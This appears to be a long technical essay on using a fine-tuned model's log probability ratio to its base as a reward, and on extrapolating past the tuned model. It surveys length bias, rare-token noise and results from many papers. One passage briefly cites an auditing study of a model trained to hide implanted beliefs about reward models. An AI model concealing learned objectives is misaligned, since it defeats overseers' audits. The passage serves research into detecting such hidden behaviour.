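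The company's model learned from examples, which changes more of the text than reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems either by reinforcement learning or by imitating a larger model's solutions. On a riddle about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after imitation. On a request for a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158, and the imitating model's changed words included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are habits from solving mathematics problems.

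The imitating model's longer deliberation probably explains part of this gap. But Huan and colleagues also trained a version on solutions without long deliberation, and its KL divergence from the base on an instruction-following test was 0.283, compared with 0.019 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The Qwen team also found that imitation changed predictions at many more positions. The log ratio for the letters will therefore probably reward habits spread through the whole reply, including some irrelevant to the customer's question.

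Even the strongest disagreements between two models can be trivial. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations from two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at the positions where the releases disagreed most. The continuations differed mainly in minor wording and in formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around a formula. Their disagreement score favors positions where both models are confident, and models are often confident about formatting, so the score may understate differences in substance.

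### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

A few thousand letters by one person are a narrow training set. The letters share a subject and a setting as well as a style, and fine-tuning on them raises the probability of all three.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had each been fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its internal activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text much like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned to love cats began a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with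 access to these results identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by favoring cake in every context. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of each fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

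Adding one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces, though the models also learned the intended facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no traces. The log ratio of a model fine-tuned only on letters is therefore likely to contain much more incidental material than that of a model fine-tuned on varied data.

The same lean toward the training subject appears in output probabilities, which the log ratio compares. *Diff Mining* records which tokens' logits rise most at the start of ordinary web texts and counts how often each token is among them. At any one position, ranking tokens by log ratio gives the same order. One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then learned to hide them. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched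 the belief that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate.

Some of the tokens reflected incidental features of the training data. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and code comments, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

Contrastive decoding diffing produces whole passages rather than lists of tokens. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) sample at λ = 2 with the plausibility cutoff and without chat formatting, starting from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The". They tested 20 models fine-tuned on synthetic documents full of false facts and recovered several specific details from 16 of them. From a model that had learned a false account of a drug's approval, they recovered the drug's name, a 12–0 committee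 vote and a 37% reduction in patients' decline.

They also kept finding the name of a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name as an expert on many subjects.

| Subject of the false facts | Training documents that name her | Amplified samples that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
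| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The figure "47%" also appeared in samples on three unrelated subjects, and "groundbreaking" appeared in samples on all five subjects, so the accidental content was about as noticeable as the intended facts. In the drug-approval models, nearly half of the samples named a person nobody had meant to teach the model about.

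On four of the subjects, her name wasn't noticeably more common in the amplified samples than in the documents. This is weak evidence against exaggeration, because the samples stopped after 300 tokens and the comparison doesn't include the tuned models' ordinary rates. On cake baking, her name was 98 times as common in the samples as in the documents. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a later step in preparing the training data may have added her name, but they couldn't confirm it.

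The letters will also contain accidents of this kind. If many of them date from a winter with a postal strike, the tuned model will mention strikes more often than the base model, which almost never does. The log ratio for those mentions will therefore be high, and a strength above 1 could make the model mention the strike even in letters written in July.

A side effect of fine-tuning can show up more often than the intended behavior. Kempf and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using ordinary requests from chatbot users. An AI judge found a difference in harmful advice in 3.4% of the comparisons and a difference in brevity in 82.6%. The fine-tuned model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

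### Length as a feature

The log ratio of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so it depends on length. On the tuned model's own replies, the average term is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If that average is 0.05 per token, a typical 100-token letter has a log ratio of 5 and a typical 200-token letter has a log ratio of 10. At λ = 2, whole-text tilting then boosts the longer letter about 150 times as much as the shorter one. On the base model's own replies, the average term is zero or negative, so extra length doesn't raise the log ratio on average. Dividing by the base model therefore removes raw probability's bias toward short replies, but it introduces a bias toward more text that resembles the demonstrations.

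The bias doesn't affect the optimum at λ = 1, because the target there is the tuned model, including its usual length. Token-level tilting changes length only through individual choices, such as whether to end the letter or begin another paragraph, because it doesn't add up the ratios of a whole reply.

Most of the evidence on length comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the log ratio of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one, using the model before DPO training as the reference. Researchers call this log ratio, multiplied by a constant, the implicit reward. It has the same form as the reward for the letters, but the model in the numerator learned from preferences between replies rather than demonstrations.

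*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured how much DPO can amplify a small preference for length. The preferred replies in a dialogue dataset averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76. In a summary dataset, the averages were 38 and 35. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model made the answers even longer.

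Researchers have proposed several causes for the log ratio's bias toward long answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) attributes it to human annotators who favor wordy answers. When a model's own answers were ranked by the log ratio, which the paper calls the implicit reward, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty added to the reward, the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter.

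*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes length bias to summing the log ratio over tokens. A long preferred reply has more terms in its sum than a short rejected one, so the gap between their rewards overstates the difference in quality. If the preferred reply is shorter, the gap can understate the difference.

A further cause is that the policy writes replies unlike those in the training data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the implicit reward correlates weakly with length on the original preference data but substantially on the trained policy's replies. Training with an explicit length penalty made replies shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

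These causes can work together. The annotators' preference determines which lengths the reward favors, the sum makes that effect accumulate, and the policy then produces replies of lengths not found in the training data. The company has no annotators, but its letters may be longer or shorter than the base model's replies, and the log ratio will reward that difference along with the style. In the financial-advice model, the log ratio would probably favor replies even shorter than 68 tokens.

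Length also makes the log ratio an unreliable guide to which solution to a reasoning problem is correct. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaSeR* that the log ratio of a model trained by reinforcement learning to its starting point grows in size with length.

One remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, as *Limite 1B* (2026) does in preference training for a recent language model. For the letters, this could exaggerate the demonstrated behavior in a different way. "Thank you for your patience" has a log ratio of 3.4, or about 0.6 per token if it is six tokens long. Adding 94 tokens of useful but unremarkable information, with log ratios near zero, lowers the average to 0.03, so the highest-scoring letter would contain only the thank-you.

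### Noise in rare tokens

A rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 has the same log ratio as a rise from 5% to 50%, but is much harder to estimate. Five thousand letters of 200 tokens each contain a million tokens. A word the correspondent would choose once in ten million tokens probably never appears in them. Its probability still changes during fine-tuning, because the same parameters also affect the probabilities of other words, but the change is weak evidence about the correspondent.

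Suppose each model's log probability for such a word is typically off by 1. If the errors are independent, the log ratio is typically off by 1.4, nearly twice the reward for the right deadline. A tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so the two probably share many errors, and shared errors cancel in the ratio.

The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. Brzozowski and colleagues graded how many implanted facts they recovered, on a 1-to-5 scale, with and without the plausibility cutoff. On Gemma 3 1B without the cutoff, the score fell from 4.1 at λ = 1.5 to 2.8 at λ = 11. With the usual cutoff, it stayed between 4.2 and 4.5. This fits the idea that unreliable rare tokens dominate as λ grows.

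On the much larger Qwen3 32B, however, the best score, 4.4, came at λ = 3 with no cutoff. A strict cutoff at half the top token's probability kept the score below 2 at every strength. Rare tokens therefore contain real traces of the training data as well as noise, and a cutoff removes both.

An auditor can reduce the noise by averaging. *Diff Mining* works well with about 30,000 positions, so an accidental rise at one of them has little effect. The Qwen team compared models with a divergence that has an upper limit, partly so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate. A reward for a single sampled token has neither averaging nor an upper limit unless the developer adds one.

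Very small probabilities aren't always noisy. *LaSeR* reports that after the end of a solution, the reference model assigns an unused special token a probability below about 2 in a billion, yet the token's log probability hardly varies between problems. The noise is probably worse for words that are rare but possible, because their probability depends on the context.

When the tuned model is larger than the base model, the log ratio can also reward substance that the tuned model learned before fine-tuning. Suppose a large tuned model gives the name of a small Welsh town a probability of 10%, and a small base model gives it 0.01%. The name then has a log ratio of 6.9, twice that of the stock opening, although no letter mentioned the town. If neither model has learned about the town, the ratio compares two unrelated guesses, whose errors are less likely to cancel than those of a tuned model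 and its own base.

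## What happens when the reward is learned from demonstrations?

To learn a reward from the correspondent's letters, the company would fine-tune a base model on them, compute the log ratio of the tuned model to the base, and train a policy with that ratio as the reward. Nobody ranks or grades any replies, so the reward comes entirely from the letters. Two papers from October 2025 used this method on instruction-following data, one of them with a half-trained model in place of the base. In both, the policy mostly scored higher than the tuned model it started from.

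### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and infers a reward that would make the behavior optimal. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on demonstrations is a special case of it. The proof assumes that a policy earns a bonus for staying random (an entropy bonus) on top of its reward. After the text so far, *h*, each possible next token *v* has a value *Q*(*h*, *v*), which is the token's own reward plus the value *V* of the longer text. The optimal policy satisfies

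$$\log\pi(v\mid h)=Q(h,v)-V(h),\qquad V(h)=\log\sum_{v}e^{Q(h,v)}.$$

A language model turns its logits into probabilities by the same formula, so the logits can serve as *Q*. An existing method, IQ-Learn, looks for the *Q* that maximizes the average over the demonstrations of

$$\sum_t\big[Q(h_t,v_t)-V(h_{t+1})\big]-V(h_0).$$

*V* is zero after the reply ends, so moving each *V* term back one position turns this into the sum of *Q*(*h*_t, *v*_t) − *V*(*h*_t). That sum is the log probability of the demonstration, so maximizing it is ordinary fine-tuning.

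The tuned model therefore contains a reward only in the sense that it is already the best policy for some reward. Training on that reward with the same entropy bonus would reproduce the tuned model. To get a different model, a developer has to give the reward more weight, which is extrapolation, or stop training before it reaches the optimum.

Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in estimated reward minus an error term. The error term is twice the maximum reply length times the largest error in any token's reward. With their limit of 1,024 tokens, a per-token error of 0.01 could cancel a gain of 20 in a reply's total reward. The largest error is probably on some rare token, so we can conclude little from this guarantee about the texts where the log ratio is least reliable.

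Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the base model. The inferred reward is then the log ratio of the tuned model to the base, times the penalty's coefficient, plus terms for the value of the text. They start from the aim of matching the demonstrators' behavior while staying close to the base, and measure the mismatch by total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. The objective reduces to the average log ratio on the demonstrations. The base model's part of it doesn't depend on the model in training, so it has no gradient, and what remains is ordinary fine-tuning. (The step uses a formula that holds only for rewards between −½ and ½, and log ratios often fall outside that range.)

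Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does nothing to hold the model near its base. Wang and colleagues compensated with a lower learning rate, a quarter of the usual one for Llama 3 8B and a twentieth for Mistral 7B. They followed fine-tuning with DPO on preference data rather than training a policy on the log ratio, so their experiments have no strength λ. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed model, rose from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral and from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama.

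They also tried a different measure of mismatch, Pearson's χ². This gives an objective that peaks when the log ratio of a demonstration, adjusted for the value terms, reaches 2, and falls if the demonstration becomes more probable still. The tuned models were slightly weaker on AlpacaEval 2, but after DPO the Llama model gained another 0.7 points and the Mistral model another 1.6. Both changes limit how far fine-tuning moves the model, and so how large the log ratio gets. The same λ would therefore push a model less if the company had fine-tuned it gently.

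### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues based a training method on their argument. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 prompts and answers from Open-Orca, a collection with many answers written by language models, and saved a checkpoint halfway through. The policy started as a copy of the tuned model and answered the same prompts. The reward for each token in its answers was the token's log probability under the tuned model minus its log probability under the halfway checkpoint.

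REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, then made each token more or less likely in proportion to the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. An early token therefore gets credit for the rewards of later tokens it leads to, so the training target is the whole-text optimum rather than the token-level target of distillation.

The comparison also includes a version with no denominator, whose reward is the log probability alone, which favors short answers. The table shows how often each version beat the tuned model in AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4o, so 50% is a draw.

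| Model | Halfway checkpoint as denominator | Same reward, paid in full at the last token | No denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

On two other sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and LIMA, the full method won 55.2% to 66.8% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations from 1 to 10, scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so the fall in the last column is consistent with the predicted bias toward short answers but doesn't confirm it.

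The two versions in the middle columns use the same total reward and so have the same optimum, but on Mistral one beat the tuned model and the other lost to it. The outcome evidently depends on how training assigns credit as well as on the reward, and a policy trained on this reward may be far from the optimum even if it beats the tuned model.

Almost nothing in the objective limits how far the policy can move. The published loss has no KL term, and the settings include a KL weight of 0.00001 but no reference model for it. If the reference is the fine-tuned model, the optimal policy multiplies that model's probability for each reply by the fine-tuned-to-base probability ratio raised to the power 100,000. This is practically the same as having no penalty, in which case one reply gets all the probability. The learning rate and the length of training must therefore have kept the policy's output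 readable.

Li, Vu and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of both models to test whether the gain came only from a sharper output distribution. The policy kept a clear lead on LIMA at every temperature, and the lead was slightly smaller at a temperature of 1, where it should have been largest if sharpening were the only cause. They also report that the policy's KL divergence fell rapidly with length, which agrees with earlier findings that such training mostly changes the first few tokens. In the letters, the greeting and opening thanks would be the first places to look for exaggeration.

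### What the halfway checkpoint removes

With the halfway checkpoint as the denominator, the reward reflects only what changed in the second half of fine-tuning. The table shows how this could affect the reward for three features of the letters, using invented rates for the halfway checkpoint. The last two columns show how much each feature adds to a reply's reward.

| Feature | Base | Halfway | Tuned | Reward, base as denominator | Reward, halfway checkpoint as denominator |
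|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Thank you for your patience" | 2% | 57% | 60% | 4.30 | 0.12 |
| Gives the company's own returns address | 1% | 40% | 90% | 6.79 | 2.60 |
| Mentions the postal strike | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 3.01 | 2.32 |

The opening loses nearly all of its reward, while the address keeps more than a third and the accidental mention of the strike keeps three quarters. Using a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning as the denominator could therefore prevent the company's model from exaggerating the most obvious mannerisms, but it could still exaggerate whatever was memorized late in fine-tuning.

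Wang and colleagues tracked a quantity, computed from the model's logits just before its answer begins, that they interpret as the value of the prompt. Both this quantity and the model's scores after DPO leveled off within about 150 steps of fine-tuning. This suggests that the model learns its broad manner of answering early, though a single number per prompt can't show which habits it has learned.

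Li, Vu and colleagues chose a checkpoint from about halfway through fine-tuning as the denominator because it gave higher win rates in their experiments than earlier or later ones. They attribute the lower win rates to inflated, noisy rewards when the denominator is too weak, and to a vanishing signal when it is too close to the tuned model. Exaggerated style could also have lowered the win rates of policies trained with early denominators, but win rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

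### With the base model as denominator

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 326,000 demonstrations. They then trained each tuned model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on prompts from another dataset. The reward was the log ratio of the fine-tuned model to the base model itself.

Their KL coefficient was 0.2 or 0.5, again without saying which model the penalty was measured against. λ was 6 or 3 if that was the tuned model, where such training usually starts, and 5 or 2 if it was the base. At any of these values, the exact optimum would turn many occasional habits into constant ones. But the policy probably stopped well short of that optimum, because the learning rate was at most a tenth of the lowest they tried for fine-tuning and training made only two or three passes over the prompts.

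When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues rewarded each token as the model wrote it, answers grew steadily longer during training and their quality fell. They found that almost every token had a reward of zero or more, while the token that ends the answer received no extra reward. They then gave the whole log ratio as a single reward at the end of the answer, which stopped the runaway growth. But an answer's total reward is the same under both schemes, and later rewards were not discounted, so this change can't have changed the optimum. It changed how PPO estimated each token's contribution, and may only have slowed the policy's progress toward long answers.

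The benchmark scores suggest that some of the growth remained. One experiment also used 9,000 GPT-4 answers as demonstrations. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and GSM8k tests school mathematics. The last two columns show AlpacaEval win rates before and after a statistical adjustment for answer length.

| Model | IFEval | GSM8k | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length |
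|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 30.6% | 37.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 46.4% | 35.2% | 16.2% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B, policy | 49.4% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 28.3% | 50.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 31.5% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, policy | 45.4% | 53.2% | 23.5% | 19.2% |

For both models, the plain win rate rose and the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, so the policies' answers were almost certainly longer than the tuned models', and the judge preferred them more often because of their length. Without the GPT-4 answers in the demonstrations, Mistral's adjusted rate improved from 9.0% to 12.5%, but its plain rate nearly tripled, from 4.6% to 13.2%.

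Simple exaggeration doesn't explain the other two columns. Fine-tuning lowered both models' mathematics scores, but the policies trained on the log ratio scored higher than their base models. If they had only extended the change from base to tuned, they should have scored even lower than the tuned models. This may be because, even when fine-tuning makes a model worse at mathematics overall, the ratio still tends to be higher for the correct solutions among those the policy writes. Training on the ratio would then favor correct solutions. Further fine-tuning on the same demonstrations didn't have this effect. In the experiment without the GPT-4 answers, going from two passes over the data to six cut Mistral's mathematics score from 46.5% to 29.0%, whereas training on the log ratio left it at 46.9%.

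### Rewards that change with the policy

Two papers from 2024 learned a reward from demonstrations in a way that can correct overshoot. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN. In each round, the current model answers the prompts from the demonstrations, and training raises the log ratio of the new model to the current one on the demonstrated answers and lowers it on the model's own. The denominator is thus the previous round's model, and the target is

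$$p_{\text{new}}\propto p_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{demonstrations}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This optimum is again a ratio, now with the demonstrations themselves in the numerator. If the policy starts to thank customers too often, its effusive letters become examples to avoid in the next round. Training can settle only where the policy matches the demonstrations, whereas a fixed log ratio keeps rewarding the same habits however common they become.

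Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1, an exponent of 10, which is still extreme in theory. For a single habit, one exact round would multiply the difference between the model's log-odds and the demonstrations' by 1 − 1/β, which is −9. A model that hedges in 10% of letters when the correspondent hedges in 20% would jump to 99.7%, then fall to almost zero in the next round. But over four rounds, the average score on a leaderboard of six benchmarks rose smoothly from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2, so each round must have stopped far short of its target. For the last round they raised β to 5, at which an exact round would close a fifth of the gap.

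Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, trained a separate reward along with the policy. Training raises the reward on demonstrated answers and lowers it on the policy's current answers, while the policy maximizes the reward under a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model. The reference model serves as the denominator, and the strength is one over the penalty's coefficient. Their method raised the average on the same leaderboard from 59.5% to 61.0%.

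They give an example in which this approach is less extreme than imitation. Suppose a reference model assigns equal probability to three possible replies, and the only demonstration is one of them. Ordinary fine-tuning, taken to its limit, raises that reply's probability to 100%. If the learned reward can't exceed twice the penalty's coefficient, the probability reaches at most 79%. A log ratio has no such limit, and if a company computes it from an overfitted model, the reward will be overfitted too.

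### Why could a reward beat direct imitation?

The policy learns about the correspondent only through the letters, which fine-tuning has already used. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, passing data through a reward can lose information but can't add any, and sampling from the policy can't add any either. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, and training is exact, learning a reward and then optimizing it gives the same policy as fitting the data directly. They also prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss makes the same updates, on average, as ordinary fine-tuning.

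In practice, learning a reward first and then training on it often works better than training on the data directly. When Swamy and colleagues used preference data to train models to summarize Reddit posts, learning a reward first gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher across datasets of different sizes. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A model can learn the simple judgment from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple judgment. To test this, they tried tasks where judging is about as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one point. When summaries were scored by word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the advantage disappeared.

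This explanation doesn't transfer well to the log ratio. The reward model in those experiments gave one score to a finished summary, whereas a sum of token log probabilities assigns every token a value that already accounts for what comes later. Learning those values is as hard as learning to write. In the same experiments, rewards made from a policy's log probabilities predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the single-score model, and adding a reference model, as in the log ratio, reduced their accuracy further. But choosing the best of several samples from a DPO-trained policy by that policy's own log ratio still raised its win rate.

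Extra prompts can't fully explain the gains either. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used prompts that had no demonstrations, but Li, Vu and colleagues saw gains using only the fine-tuning prompts. The equivalence proofs assume that the reward and the penalty are in balance, but both methods set the penalty far lower. This allowed their policies to move past the tuned model, which probably produced some of the gain.

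### What the judges measured

All of the results for Dense-Path REINFORCE come from language models acting as judges. Like the volunteers who compared a chatbot's guided and unguided replies, a judge choosing the better of two answers may well pick the exaggerated one. The demonstrations also came largely from language models, and a judge such as GPT-4o may share their habits. It might be less favorable to an exaggerated version of a human writer's habit, such as frequent use of "perhaps".

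The evidence for Self-Rewarding PPO is stronger in this respect because it includes results on IFEval and GSM8k, which don't depend on a judge's preferences. The gains on those tests show that the log ratio of a tuned model to its base can reward better answers, though the win rates show that it can also reward longer ones.

None of these papers measured overshoot against the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues came closest by showing a few sample answers. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the model at first made up percentages, but after one round of SPIN it responded that it lacked current data, as the demonstration did. They note that answers from later rounds were usually more concise and closer to the demonstrations, but they didn't quantify either change. Li, Vu and colleagues had demonstrations, tuned models and policies for the same 100,000 prompts. They could have compared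 the average answer length of all three to see whether the policy moved toward the demonstrations or past them.

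## Can going past the tuned model be an improvement?

Some students trained with a strength above 1 solve more mathematics problems than the tuned models that taught them. As with guidance in image models, the extra strength may make up for fine-tuning that stopped partway to the behavior the developer wanted.

Going past the tuned model can be an improvement only if fine-tuning moved the model in the right direction and the desired behavior lies further in that direction. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers comes close to meeting both conditions, because it rewards only correct answers and a model that still gets half the problems wrong has room to improve. Nearly all the evidence for extrapolated training in language models comes from models tuned this way.

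### Strengths from 0 to 1.5

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. They used reinforcement learning to tune one copy on 57,000 hard mathematics problems for 500 steps and another on 25,000 programming problems for 300 steps. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or a program that passed all its tests, and 0 otherwise. They then distilled each tuned model into the original model for 50 steps. The original model was the denominator of the log ratio, and λ ranged from 0 (no training) to 1.5 in steps of 0.25.

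The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (λ = 0) | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Tuned model | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

As λ increased from 0 to 1, accuracy and response length rose from the base model's level to the tuned model's. At λ = 1.25, the students outscored their teachers on all seven benchmarks. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and lower the scores, while responses kept getting longer.

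The gains in accuracy at 1.25 were small, with an amplification *A* of 1.07 for mathematics and 1.10 for programming. The formula for a habit that is present or absent predicts an accuracy of 56% in mathematics and 63% in programming. The formula is only a rough guide to an average over problems of very different difficulty, but the mathematics score fell well short of its prediction.

Yang and colleagues attribute the growing length of the responses to the log ratio's bias toward long ones. They think the trouble at 1.5 arises because the student learns to favor the tokens with the highest ratios, including some whose ratios are very high only because of errors. Some responses may also have reached the 16,384-token limit before giving an answer.

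### Was the tuned model simply undertrained?

The tuned models were trained without a KL penalty, so the earlier conversion between λ and the penalty doesn't apply to them. They fell short of the best possible policy partly because training ended. A strength of 1.25 can therefore be seen as a guess about where more training would have led.

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained the mathematics teacher for another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its average rose from 46.0% to 46.9%, still below the 48.0% the student reached in 50 steps of distillation. Extrapolation therefore raised the score more than this small amount of extra training did.

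When the teachers were trained much longer, for 1,200 steps, they scored 51.9% in mathematics and 63.1% in programming, above the students that had extrapolated from the less-trained teachers. Students that extrapolated from these stronger teachers at λ = 1.25 scored 52.2% and 64.3%. Their advantage over the teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 in mathematics, as we would expect if most of the original gain had made up for unfinished training. In programming it grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2. In similar experiments by another group, the average score varied by about a point between runs that differed only in their random seed, so these differences are close to the noise.

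Extrapolation also helped to merge the two teachers into one student. With ordinary distillation from both, the student scored 46.4% in mathematics and 60.6% in programming, slightly below the programming teacher. With λ = 1.25 the scores were 47.7% and 62.0%, and Yang and colleagues report that this was the only method whose student beat both teachers on every benchmark. The student's next-token choices were also more varied than with ordinary distillation, whereas guidance reduced variety in images. Yang and colleagues think the longer responses explain the student's greater variety.

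In another experiment, the teacher was a much larger model that averaged 59.7% in mathematics. Raising λ from 1 to 1.25 improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1% to 25.4% and a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%. Both students stayed far below the teacher, so here extrapolation helped them get closer to the teacher's score, not exceed it. In these runs, the denominator of the log ratio was the student before training. Using the teacher's own base instead, when it was available, improved the results further.

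### Other groups' results

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, compared λ = 1 and λ = 1.25 for five pairs of teacher and student, again on mathematics. The higher strength raised the average by 1.3 to 4.3 points in four pairs and lowered it by 6.3 in the fifth. No extrapolated student reached its teacher's average. The fifth pair was the only one whose teacher, MiMo-7B, came from a different model family than its student. Because the denominator was the student's starting point, the ratio probably included many differences between the two families that were unrelated to solving problems.

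Li, Chen and colleagues got worse results from extrapolation. They used four models tuned on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and started each student from its tuned model's base. The table also includes their alternative method, which trains the student to match internal activations instead of probabilities.

| Base model | Base | Tuned | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | Activations, λ = 1 | Activations, λ = 1.25 |
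|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 17.3% | 18.3% |

With probabilities, the students at λ = 1.25 did worse than their teachers on all four pairs. But on three of those pairs, ordinary distillation had already left the student worse than its starting point, so extrapolation can't be the only problem. The single-token noise described earlier is a likely cause, because Li, Chen and colleagues averaged over only 16 responses per training step, compared with 1,024 in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

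### Extrapolating activations and weights

In the activation method, the software runs the tuned model and its base on the text the student writes and compares their activations at every layer. The student's activations *h* are then trained toward

$$h_{\text{target}}=h_{\text{tuned}}+(\lambda-1)\,(h_{\text{tuned}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

At λ = 1.25, the average score was higher than the tuned model's on all four pairs, but on three of them the margin was smaller than the typical variation between runs.

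Li, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the direction in which they moved the target mattered. On the R1-Distill pair, leaving the target in place gave 54.5%, moving it in a random direction gave 55.0%, and moving it the same distance in the direction of the tuning gave 56.4%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the direction.

Going past λ = 1 shortened responses with activations but lengthened them with probabilities. With activations, responses on this pair averaged 7,430 tokens at λ = 0.5, 5,726 at λ = 1 and 5,325 at λ = 2. Reinforcement learning had apparently made this model's solutions shorter, and extrapolation continued the change. With probabilities, length was about 7,000 tokens at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 but 8,704 at λ = 2, while the score for correct formatting fell from 81% at λ = 1 to 64% at λ = 2. That lengthening went against the direction of the tuning, so it was a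 breakdown in training rather than an exaggeration of the tuned behavior. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the tuned models wrote longer responses than their base, so the extra length at 1.25 could be a true exaggeration.

Li, Chen and colleagues warn that going beyond the teacher could amplify any errors or biases it picked up in training. Their students also learn from activations that no model has produced, so safety tests of the teacher may not apply to the students.

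A simpler method, ExPO (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), adds a multiple of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the tuned weights, with no further training. For small changes in the weights, log probabilities change roughly in proportion, so this is approximately the same as raising λ. When Yang and colleagues tried ExPO with multiples of 0.25 and 0.5, it scored 45.8% in mathematics and 61.0% in programming, both 0.2 points below the tuned models. When they used it to merge the two teachers, it scored 45.0% in mathematics but 62.6% in programming, slightly better than extrapolated distillation. They compared only accuracy, not ExPO's effect on length or style.

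### Passing the tuned model without exaggerating

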